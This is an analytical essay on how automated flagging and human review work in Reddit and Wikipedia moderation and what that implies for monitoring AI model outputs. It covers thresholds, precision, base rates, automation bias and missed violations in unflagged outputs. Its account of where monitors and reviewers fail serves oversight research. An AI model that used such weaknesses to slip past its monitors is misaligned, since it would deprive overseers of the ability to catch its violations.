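# Lessons from automated community moderation for AI-assisted oversight

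## How automated flagging and human review fit together

Content moderation means deciding what may stay on a website where the public can post. Volunteers do much of this work on Wikipedia and on Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities called subreddits. They cannot read everything posted in a large community, so they rely on software that flags some posts for review and lets the rest through. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) describes this as a form of triage, in which the software sorts and a person makes the final decision.

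People who oversee AI systems now work in a similar way. A widely used AI assistant or agent produces more text and takes more actions than any staff could check. The company running it can have a second program, often another AI model, screen the outputs and pass a small share to a person, who decides whether each one broke the rules.

Both arrangements save a great deal of reading, but they also let software choose what people look at, a choice readers used to make themselves. This could make human judgment better or worse. Volunteer moderators have worked this way for longer than most reviewers of AI outputs. Reddit's main tool dates from 2013, and researchers have had years to study its logs and interview the moderators who use it.

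### From item to decision

Automated community moderation and AI-assisted oversight follow the same sequence of steps, so the same few terms can describe both. An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a post, a Wikipedia edit or a model's reply. A *flagger* is any automated tool that marks items for human attention. A *reviewer* is the person who decides on an item, called a moderator in an online community.

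Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant and forbids it to promise refunds that staff have not approved. The assistant writes to a customer, "You'll have your money back by Friday." The flagger gives this reply, the item, a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The shop has set a *threshold* of 0.7, and because the score is higher, the reply goes into the *queue*, the list of flagged items waiting for a reviewer. With a score of 0.65, it would have gone to the customer without anyone at the shop seeing it. The reviewer reads back through the conversation, finds that a colleague approved the refund that morning, and clears the reply. A decision like this, which reverses what the flagger did or recommended, is an *override*.

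The remaining step is to correct the flagger. If it keeps making the same mistake, someone can change the threshold, rewrite the rule or retrain the flagger on the reviewers' decisions. But this only works for errors that people discover, and they discover wrongful removals differently from missed violations. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed five Reddit moderators for *ModSandbox* about how they find such errors. The moderators learned of posts their software had missed when members reported them. They learned of wrongful removals when the author complained or when a moderator searched the log of past actions, which one of the five admitted to not doing very often, so a wrongful removal can go unnoticed if the author leaves without complaining.

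AI oversight probably can't rely on user reports as much as a subreddit can. Hundreds of people may read a post, and any of them can report it, but a chatbot's reply often has only one reader. If that reader asked for something forbidden and got it, they have little reason to report it.

### Three kinds of flagger

The simplest flagger is a keyword rule. Reddit's version is AutoModerator, which a moderator named Chad Birch wrote in 2013 and which Reddit built into the site in 2015. In 2021, by Song and colleagues' account, it removed about 103.6 million pieces of content, or 58.9% of everything that moderators took down. Each subreddit's moderators write their own rules in a plain-text format called YAML. A rule against spam from new accounts could look like this:

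```
type: comment
body (includes): ["promo code", "gift card"]
author:
    account_age: "< 7 days"
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible spam from a new account"
```

The lines above "action" are checks, and the rule applies only to a comment that meets all of them. Here the comment must contain one of the two phrases, and its author's account must be less than a week old. Moderators can also check a post's length or its number of user reports, and they can reverse a check so that it excludes posts that match. Scored, another forum site with a similar filter, gives an example rule that removes a post if its title contains "yoda" but not "lemons" and its author's reputation score is below 350.

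The "action" line settles what part the human plays. AutoModerator has three main options:

| Action | What members see | Where moderators find the post | If no moderator acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The post stays up | In the queue | It stays up |
| Filter | The post disappears | In the queue | It stays hidden |
| Remove | The post disappears | In the log and the list of removed posts | It stays hidden |

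With "report", the moderator acts after members have had a chance to see the post. With "filter", the moderator acts before members see it, but every innocent author whom the rule catches has to wait. With "remove", no person makes a decision unless somebody complains or checks the removed posts. A company that oversees an AI model has much the same options. It can deliver an output and review it later, hold it until a person approves it, or block it outright.

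A keyword rule either matches a comment or doesn't, so moderators have no score to adjust. A spammer who writes "pr0mo code" gets through until a moderator adds that spelling to the list.

A classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples people have labeled as acceptable or not, then gives each new item a score estimating how closely it resembles the unacceptable ones. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, uses this kind of scoring. According to its *How to automate your moderation policy*, each comment gets a severity rating in categories such as bullying. The website's owner sets the threshold, which is the rating at which the software deletes a comment, marks it as spam or holds it for a moderator. The rating appears as a tag on the comment whether or not any rule acted on it, so moderators see the two together. Wikipedia's scoring system for edits,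 which a later section covers, works on the same principle.

A large language model can work from written rules. The shop in the earlier example could give one this instruction: "Flag any reply that promises a refund, unless staff approved the refund earlier in the conversation." A model that followed it correctly would have let the reply about Friday through. A list of keywords could not express that exception. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to work from written rules as the main change from older classifiers, which needed thousands of hand-labeled examples. A language model can also take a post's context into account and produce an explanation of why the post breaks the rules. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reported that Reddit has begun to offer moderators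 a tool of this kind, Rules Hub, which they can set to queue, filter or remove posts.

Written rules do not settle where to draw the line, however. Kath and colleagues cite work in which some earlier language models consistently labeled too few messages as abusive and others too many, depending on their training. Two models with the same written policy could therefore send quite different posts to the review queue. Running a large model on every post is also often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so platforms tend to use small, fast models for most content and save the large one for sarcasm, cultural references and other gray areas. As a result, a single pipeline may contain several models, each of which misses different things.

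None of this depends on whether a person or a program wrote the item. *VIRENA* (2026) describes a research platform where human participants and AI agents exchange messages. Researchers can build an automated moderator from keywords, a search pattern or a prompt to a language model, and set it to monitor the humans, the agents or both.

### Reddit's moderation queue

Posts that AutoModerator reports or filters wait in the moderation queue, or modqueue. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators, who together moderated more than 400 subreddits, about how they use it. Items enter the queue when a member reports them, when AutoModerator or another custom tool flags them, or when Reddit's site-wide spam detection picks them up. The queue shows each item with its author, the number of reports and a little context. Moderators mostly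 approve or remove items, but they can also mark them as spam or lock a thread to prevent further replies. Each moderator can see flagged items from all their subreddits in one queue.

Moderators can also act on posts they come across while browsing, but in a large subreddit they see only a small part of what people write this way. They still need the queue for filtered posts, since it is the only place on Reddit where they can review those posts systematically. If they neglect it, AutoModerator's provisional decisions become final.

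The workload varies by community. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) describes a forum whose moderators recheck posts that members or AutoModerator have reported, and discuss violations, typically about ten a day, in a private chat. Some of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey treated the queue as a checklist to clear, while others read it for patterns across the community. Most said they regularly left the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the author's history or earlier decisions on the same item. The queue often doesn't show enough context for moderators to judge a flagged item.

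Outsiders can't easily learn how well moderators judge what they see in the moderation queue. *Modeling the Modqueue* (2024) points out that researchers would need intrusive tracking tools, which many moderators might not accept, to observe which reports a moderator opens and how they sort them.

### A worked example

A flagger changes the mix of items that a reviewer sees. Suppose an AI model produces 100,000 outputs and 500 of them break the rules, so the *base rate* (the share of outputs that are violations) is 0.5%. A flagger marks 450 of the 500 violations, a *recall* of 90%. It also wrongly marks 2% of the 99,500 harmless outputs, which is its false-alarm rate.

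| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

The queue holds 2,440 outputs. At a minute each, one person could read them in about 41 hours, compared with nearly 1,670 hours for the full set. Only 450 of the 2,440 are real violations, so the flagger's *precision*, the share of flagged items that break the rules, is 18%.

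That figure is low because the base rate of violations is low, even though the flagger wrongly marks only one harmless output in fifty. Harmless outputs outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so 2% of the harmless outputs is far more than 90% of the violations. If 5,000 of the 100,000 outputs broke the rules, the same flagger would mark 4,500 violations and 1,900 harmless outputs, and its precision would be 70%. Readers therefore learn little about a flagger from its precision unless they also know the base rate.

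Low base rates are realistic for large platforms. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. This figure is only a rough guide to the share that broke Meta's rules, because it leaves out violations that Meta missed and includes mistaken removals.

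Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the flagger in the example might catch 70% of violations and raise false alarms on 0.6% of harmless outputs. The queue would shrink to 947 items, of which 350 would be real violations, and precision would double to 37%. Missed violations would triple, from 50 to 150. Compared with this higher threshold, the lower one requires about 1,500 extra reviews to catch 100 more violations, or about 15 reviews for each. Whether those reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does, which the flagger's score doesn't measure.

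At the original threshold, the flagger misses 50 of the 500 violations, about one in every 1,950 of the 97,560 unflagged outputs. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes on the queue would therefore stop only 450. A team that looks only at its queue also cannot tell whether its flagger misses 50 violations or 500. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about half a violation on average.

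The example also assumes that each output clearly breaks the rules or clearly doesn't, but *Venire* (2024) cites audits of moderators' decisions that found disagreement rates as high as 16% and 23%. If two reviewers disagreed on 16% of the example's queue, that would be about 390 items, almost as many as the real violations in it. This disagreement also makes any estimate of precision or recall uncertain, because somebody's judgment has to serve as the right answer.

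A reviewer who cleared all 2,440 flagged items unread would be right 82% of the time but catch no violations, while one who blocked them all would stop every violation in the queue along with 1,990 harmless outputs. Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell the two groups apart, and the items that reach reviewers tend to be the difficult ones. Samory, in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, compared posts from 49 Reddit communities and found that posts moderators had approved resembled removed posts more closely than they resembled posts no moderator had reviewed. A moderator who works mainly from flagged posts therefore sees an unrepresentative sample of the community's posts, with many close calls, and knows that each one has already been marked as suspect. That knowledge may sharpen the reviewer's attention, but it may also lead to automation bias, in which a person follows the flag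 when their own check would have given a better answer, or to misplaced confidence in the 97,560 unflagged outputs.

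## What theories of alarms and attention predict

Psychologists were studying how people use fallible alarms well before Reddit had AutoModerator. Their participants watched cockpit gauges or searched images for weapons and tumors. Like moderators, they had to decide how much weight to give an alarm that was sometimes wrong, and how much to rely on it when it did not go off.

### Sensitivity and criterion

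Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion separately, whereas an error rate combines them. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the reviewer can tell violations from harmless items, and the *criterion* (c) is how much evidence the reviewer wants before blocking something. A strict moderator and a lenient one may have the same sensitivity and still remove very different numbers of posts.

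Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H (the share of violations that the reviewer blocks) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks):

```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]
```

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who blocks 84% of violations and 16% of harmless items has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. The criterion is positive for reviewers who lean toward clearing items and negative for those who lean toward blocking them.

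Sensitivity depends on skill, time and the difficulty of the item. The criterion is partly a choice, and some choices are better than others. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, name what the best setting depends on: the probability of a signal, the costs of errors and the payoffs of correct responses. In its simplest form the rule is:

```
β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_M]
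c = ln(β) / d′
```

p is the probability that an item is a violation, before the reviewer reads it. C_FA is the cost of blocking a harmless item, and C_M is the cost of letting a violation through. The reviewer should block an item when its content is at least β times as likely to come from a violation as from a harmless item. The second line converts β into a criterion, assuming, as is usual, that the evidence for the two kinds of item follows bell curves of equal width.

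In the example of 100,000 outputs, the odds of a violation are about 0.23 for a flagged output (450 to 1,990) and about 0.0005 for an unflagged one (50 to 97,510). Suppose a missed violation does ten times as much harm as a wrongly blocked output, and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.

| | Flagged output | Unflagged output |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a violation before reading | 0.23 | 0.0005 |
| β | 0.44 | 195 |
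| Best criterion c | −0.41 | 2.64 |
| Violations the reviewer blocks | 92% | 5% |
| Harmless outputs the reviewer blocks | 28% | 0.01% |

The reviewer should block a flagged output even if its wording is somewhat more typical of harmless outputs than of violations, but should block an unflagged one only if its wording is 195 times more typical of a violation. The same reply could rightly be blocked if flagged and cleared if not, so some deference to a flag is rational. A careful reviewer who applies this rule to unflagged outputs will still let through 95% of the violations among them, because almost every suspicious-looking output in that group is harmless.

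Deferring to a flag becomes automation bias when the reviewer relies on it instead of reading the output. If each wrongly blocked output counts as one unit of harm and each missed violation as ten, a reviewer who blocks all 2,440 flagged outputs unread does 1,990 units of harm, and one who clears them all unread does 4,500. A reviewer who reads them and applies the best criterion wrongly blocks about 550 and misses about 36 violations, for roughly 910 units. A reviewer with no time to read should therefore follow the flag, but reading cuts the resulting harm by more than half.

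A single wrong decision doesn't establish automation bias, because even the careful reviewer in this example blocks 550 harmless outputs. Researchers have to look for a criterion that shifts more than the odds justify, or for a drop in sensitivity that occurs because the reviewer has stopped checking.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer and the flagger make their mistakes on different items. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for the rate at which flaws get past both a program's builder and its checker. It is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when both fail on the same hard cases. The same formula applies to harmless outputs that a flagger wrongly marks and a reviewer wrongly blocks. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent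 check.

### False alarms, compliance and reliance

*Compliance* is acting on a flag when one appears, and *reliance* is assuming that nothing is wrong when none does. The distinction goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and Meyer later used it to analyze ideal responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, an ideal user's compliance should depend only on precision, and their reliance only on the share of unflagged items that are harmless. In the 100,000-output example, these figures are 18% and 99.95%. A flagger that raises many false alarms should therefore make people doubt its flags, while one that misses many harmful items should make them search what it left unflagged.

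Real users don't follow this pattern. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told the students which kind of error to expect.

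| Alarm | Response time when it sounded correctly | Sensitivity (d′) to failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (no alarm to respond to) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded, so misses did not hurt compliance. False alarms slowed responses about fourfold, the "cry wolf" effect, and also damaged reliance. The alarm prone to false alarms never missed a failure, yet students using it steered worse even while it was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

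That alarm had a precision of 56%, three times that of the flagger in the worked example, but the comparison is loose because a slow response matters more for a pilot than for a moderator, who is supposed to check before acting. The drop in sensitivity is the more worrying result for moderation.

It also affects where to set the threshold. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the alarms are false. In the 100,000-output example, the lower threshold puts 450 violations in the queue and the higher one 350. If a reviewer catches 92% of the violations in the shorter queue, the lower threshold is no improvement if the extra false alarms reduce that rate below 72%.

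Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether false alarms still reduce reliance on a flagger that also misses targets. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red or green cue. When 95% of the red cues were correct, students also trusted the green ones. When only 75% were, students ignored the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students treated the red ones.

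In strict triage, reviewers have little chance to show this kind of distrust because they never see unflagged items. Reddit moderators can still browse the community, and may spend more time doing so if they no longer trust AutoModerator.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that people in a road-hazard task ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the false-alarm rate.

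### Rare violations

People are also more likely to miss something when they seldom find it. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like the ones baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that these searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Specialists show the same pattern. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

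This is the low-prevalence effect, which is mostly a change in searchers' criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criteria shifted toward answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

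The shift is in the direction given by the formula for β, since a reviewer should want more evidence when violations become rarer. It does harm when missing a violation is so serious that the reviewer should have stayed alert anyway.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that searchers were failing to see the targets. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer with a key press. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools, and people with it missed 10%. Many of the misses were therefore slips by people who had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no". Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review other remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily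 missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, which a correction key would not fix.

The effect makes violations easier for a reviewer to spot in the queue, where they are concentrated, than in the full stream of outputs. They are hardest to spot when auditing unflagged outputs, of which only 0.05% are violations in the worked example. Unusual kinds of violation may be especially easy to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

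Moderators may not behave like baggage screeners, however. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, but moderators seldom get this feedback. The same paper describes experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would earlier have left out. Judging whether a comment is harassment seems closer to this sorting task than to finding a gun in a bag, so a moderator who sees few real violations might start removing milder posts.

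One remedy is to mix in *seeded items*, known violations placed in the queue to measure whether reviewers catch them. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary searches. People found more of the rare targets in the ordinary searches without raising many false alarms. But detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the seeded ones, so seeding a queue with spam would probably do little to help reviewers detect harassment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets in this way was no more effective than having two people screen each case.

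### Automation bias

*Automation*, by Skitka, reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a moving circle while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six real ones and gave wrong instructions on six others.

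Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This meets the strict definition of automation bias, because a look at the gauge would have given the right answer each time. The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

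Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the published version of the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because the aid was right often enough to outweigh the errors it caused. Similarly, a team's total accuracy could rise after it installs a flagger, even if its reviewers become much worse at catching the flagger's mistakes.

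People can also rely too little on automated cues. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students would have scored higher by following the cues and ignoring the images. They probably differed from Skitka's participants because checking took less effort. Their only task was to look at one image, whereas Skitka's participants had to take their attention off a continuous tracking task. Moderation is closer to Skitka's setup, since checking a flag often means leaving the queue to look for context.

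A reviewer can follow a wrong flag without checking it, check it but discount what they find, or look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. A flag can also end a search too soon. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses evidence that a wrong mark on an image may lead people to stop looking early. Similarly, a reviewer who clears the one sentence a flagger highlighted might overlook a real violation two paragraphs down.

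Showing the flag after people have looked for themselves seems to help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared mammogram searches in which computer marks appeared at once with searches in which people looked first and saw the marks afterwards. Looking first reduced misses without adding false alarms. When people could choose whether to call up the marks, few did.

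### How a flagger could improve judgment

The most obvious benefit of a flagger is that it saves time. In the worked example, reviewers can spend a full minute on each flagged output, but if they reviewed all 100,000 outputs in the same hours, they would have only a second and a half for each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review is substantive only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the hours available. Naito has not calibrated this rule, but cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity. The time a flagger saves helps only if reviewers spend it reading, and a manager could instead use it to cut staff.

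Research on rare targets suggests a second benefit: reviewers who find a violation in every five or six items should stay readier to recognize one than reviewers who find one in 200. Both this effect and the cry-wolf effect are reasons to prefer a precise flagger, although it leaves more violations that nobody sees.

A flagger may also make moderators rely less on crude cues about who wrote an item. Moderators who can't read everything can easily choose what to open by whether the author is new or unregistered. If a flagger chooses by content instead, unknown authors no longer attract scrutiny just for being unknown. This fails if the flagger uses the same cue, as AutoModerator does when a rule checks the age of an account. The reviewer may then count the cue twice. If new accounts have four times the usual odds of breaking a rule, and the flagger has already allowed for this, a reviewer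 who adjusts again for a new account will treat odds of 0.23 as 0.9.

### Predictions

| Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers block an item more readily when it carries a flag. | Reviewers who read items just above and just below the threshold treat them alike. |
| As precision falls, reviewers act on correct flags more slowly or override more of them. | Reviewers handle correct flags the same way after false alarms increase. |
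| False alarms also weaken reliance, so moderators with an imprecise flagger spend more time looking through unflagged posts. | Moderators browse equally often whatever the flagger's precision. |
| Reviewers miss more violations in a random audit of unflagged items than in the queue. | Reviewers catch matching seeded items equally often in both places. |
| Flags cause automation bias, so reviewers who see them tell violations from harmless items less well than reviewers who judge the same items unmarked. | Sensitivity is equal in the two groups, and the criterion moves only as far as the odds justify. |
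| Reviewers make fewer errors if they judge an item before they see the flag. | The order makes no difference. |
| With the same staff hours, triage lets reviewers catch more violations and rely less on who the author is. | Reviewers catch no more than before, or newcomers still lose more posts than established members for the same content. |

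## What moderators say about configuring and trusting flaggers

Reddit moderators write AutoModerator's rules themselves, and nobody tells them how often those rules go wrong, unlike participants in the alarm experiments, who received a finished device and were often told what kind of mistake to expect. Researchers have asked moderators what they leave to the software and when they check its work. These answers matter more now because in August 2026 Reddit announced plans to hand much of AutoModerator's job to a language model.

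### Writing and tuning AutoModerator's rules

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 moderators about AutoModerator. Jhaver had moderated several subreddits for four years by the time MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) appeared. Moderating probably let the researchers see routine chores that people forget to mention in interviews. It may also have made them more sympathetic to moderators than to the members whose posts were removed.

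The communities in the study used AutoModerator for quite different tasks. *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (Venkatagiri, 2020) summarizes the study for a university seminar, and a reader's comment on that summary contrasts two of the subreddits. r/photoshopbattles, where members alter pictures, regulates the source and resolution of images, while r/politics accepts links only from a list of approved sites. AutoModerator is well suited to enforcing the r/politics rule, because a link either comes from a listed site or doesn't.

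Moderators rarely plan their rules in advance. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and describes trial and error. Moderators copy rules from other groups or write new ones after a problem, such as a wave of false claims about COVID-19. On Reddit, they then keep adding phrases and web domains to their lists.

The software can also change what a community requires of its members. Drawing on the 2019 study, Nayak and colleagues report that Reddit moderators have made image captions compulsory to support automation. AutoModerator matches text, so it has little to check in a picture without a caption. Even members who would never have broken a rule now have to write captions.

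Testing seems to be the weakest part of the process. The five moderators Song and colleagues interviewed had no way to estimate what a rule would do before they switched it on. When they later found mistakes, they struggled to work out which part of the rule had caused them and how to change it.

The spam rule from the first section shows the difficulty. It hides comments that contain "promo code" or "gift card" if the author's account is less than a week old. Suppose it hides a new member's question about whether a gift card offer is a scam. A moderator could take "gift card" off the list, but that would let in spam that uses those words. Shortening the one-week limit would let in spammers who wait a little. Exempting comments that contain "scam" would work until spammers began to write "not a scam". Any of these changes would release the question, but the moderator can't tell how it would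 affect other comments. A later section covers a tool that Song and colleagues built for this problem.

### Who edits the rules

Each subreddit configures AutoModerator on a wiki page that records which moderator changed what. Nayak and colleagues explain that this record lets moderators hold each other accountable. In practice, few moderators make changes. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024), summarizing the 2019 study, says that constant updating and fine-tuning added to the workload of an already limited number of skilled moderators. Another reader of Venkatagiri's notes had the impression that one person did most of the AutoModerator work in the subreddits studied, which is consistent with that shortage.

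The rest of the team then has to judge a rule by its results. Moderators who can't comfortably read the configuration can see what the rule puts in the queue, but not what it would do to a differently worded post. They might defer to the rule because a more skilled colleague wrote it, and the edit history is the main way to find out who that was. But in the summer of 2026, AutoModerator's version history displayed a deleted account in place of the editor's name in some communities, according to Reddit changelogs reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Reddit announced a fix in September.

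### What false removals cost

Moderators put up with this upkeep because AutoModerator saves them a lot of other work. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* reports that it took over menial tasks and protected moderators from some of the emotional labor of the job. But MIT Technology Review noted that people still had to clean up after it. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), moderators often have to review the posts that AutoModerator deleted or flagged and deal with complaints about its removals.

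Mistaken removals also burden the people who wrote the posts. Input's *AutoMod could help human moderators clean up sites like Reddit* points out that the software can't understand context, so it often deletes acceptable posts, and their authors then have to ask a person to review them. Authors who don't notice the removal can't ask for a review. In October 2026, Reddit began testing automatic notices for authors whose posts a moderator had removed by hand without giving a reason. According to Releasebot, the test excludes AutoModerator's removals, even though perhaps no person has reviewed them.

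If moderators judged AutoModerator by their own workload, they would count complaints but miss the authors who left without complaining. The rules could then look better than they are, especially in a community with many newcomers, who may not know they can appeal.

Missed violations are at least as hard to count. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI-generated posts. The moderators said that AutoModerator could not catch all such posts, and they suspected that they were missing many. Their suspicion is reasonable, since AI-generated text has no fixed vocabulary for a keyword rule to match, but we can't infer from it what share of these posts a subreddit misses.

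For this reason Jhaver and colleagues called for audit tools that would help moderators tune AutoModerator, and for a shared collection of these tools. An audit could be simple. Suppose a rule removed 400 comments last month, and a moderator reads 50 of them at random and finds that six were acceptable. The best estimate is that 12% of the rule's removals were wrong, or about 48 comments, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%. At a minute per comment, this would take less than an hour, and the team could estimate the rule's precision better than it could from complaints. To learn about recall, the team would also have to read unflagged posts.

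The 2019 study also called for a better division of labor between moderators and software. One way is to divide the work by the information each rule requires. AutoModerator can reliably check the age of an account or the address of a link, but it can't distinguish an insult from a complaint that quotes one. A team could let it remove posts that link to a banned site and hold posts that contain an insult in the queue for a person to review.

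### How moderators work through the queue

In spring 2025, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan asked 110 moderators what they do with the posts that reach the queue. The respondents had moderated for 5.1 years on average, and 14 spent more than 20 hours a week on it. All but four used the queue, most commonly to review content that AutoModerator or Reddit's own filters had taken down.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
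|---|---|
| Leave the queue at least sometimes to look for context | More than 84% |
| Work straight through the queue, as at least part of their approach | 56 of the 106 who use it |
| Have acted on an item at the same time as another moderator | 74.5% (13.6% had not) |
| Consult other moderators while reviewing | 58% (38% do not) |

Moderators mostly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation, because a comment that looks hostile on its own may be a joke between friends. A moderator of a subreddit about books sometimes left Reddit to look up whether a cover belonged to a real book. The newest version of the queue has panels beside each item that show some of the conversation and the author's history, yet people who used it still left. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest that these moderators may not know about the panels, may not trust them, or may do their careful reviewing in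 another version of the site.

Moderators who open the thread are not always checking the flag, so the 84% figure is less reassuring about automation bias than it may seem. One respondent said that reading the thread would not change the decision to remove a comment but was likely to turn up other people breaking the same rule. Another tried to keep the queue clear and said that it usually held fewer than 150 items, which took less than ten minutes. For a queue near that size, this comes to about four seconds an item, which is enough time to recognize obvious spam but not to read a conversation.

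Respondents also differed on which context was fair to use. When a comment might be either sarcasm or an attack, one moderator also looked for a history of trolling in other subreddits. Another refused to punish anyone for behavior outside the community. These two could reach opposite decisions on the same flagged comment without either misreading it.

### Human reports or automated flags first

Some respondents who worked through the queue in order began with the newest items so they could step in while a discussion was still going on. Others began with the oldest, which one called fairer. Respondents disagreed more sharply over whether to start with members' reports or automated flags. Those who started with reports thought they were more likely to reflect a real problem. Those who started with automated flags wanted to restore posts the software had hidden by mistake.

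Moderators can reasonably start with either reported posts or filtered ones. Reviewing reports first limits how many people see abusive posts that are still up, while reviewing filtered posts first shortens the wait for authors whose harmless posts were held. The better order depends on how many reports and filtering decisions are justified, and on how quickly each kind of harm grows. Moderators seldom have figures for any of this.

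One respondent advised new moderators to check member reports first because humans always take priority over machines. In their own routine, however, this moderator started with a list called "Requires Review" because it included filtered posts from new users who might need help urgently. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan treat this as contradictory guidance. The list also contained members' reports, which makes the contradiction milder, but the moderator's advice still didn't include the concern for new users that guided their own work.

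Moderation software doesn't always let moderators act on these preferences. One moderator wanted to see human reports before AutoModerator's flags, but the queue could not sort them that way, so they usually took the newest posts first. Someone who looked only at the order of this moderator's decisions would misjudge whom the moderator trusted.

### Collisions and second opinions

Nearly three-quarters of respondents had experienced what Bajpai and Chandrasekharan call a collision, in which two or more moderators work on the same item without knowing it. Most said it happened rarely or occasionally. Moderators in large teams experienced collisions more often, and one of them complained that duplicate reviews wasted time when there was a constant backlog. Another usually discovered a collision when trying to ban someone a colleague had already banned. Reddit's newer queue shows when other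 moderators are active, but the signal is unreliable if some of the team use an older version of the site.

Collisions, in which two moderators happen to act on the same post, duplicate work but can also reveal disagreements. Normally only one person reviews an item, so nobody learns whether a second would have agreed. When one moderator approves a post and another removes it, some teams discuss the case on Discord, a chat service. One moderator used such disagreements to teach trainees, and sometimes changed their own practice as a result. If Reddit prevented every collision, moderators would avoid the duplicated work, but teams would have to arrange some second reviews on purpose to find out how often they disagree.

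Moderators who were unsure could also leave an item for somebody else. Some attached a note, while others mentioned only skipping it. Skipping avoids a hasty decision, but if several moderators skip the same filtered post, its author waits while each assumes a colleague will deal with it.
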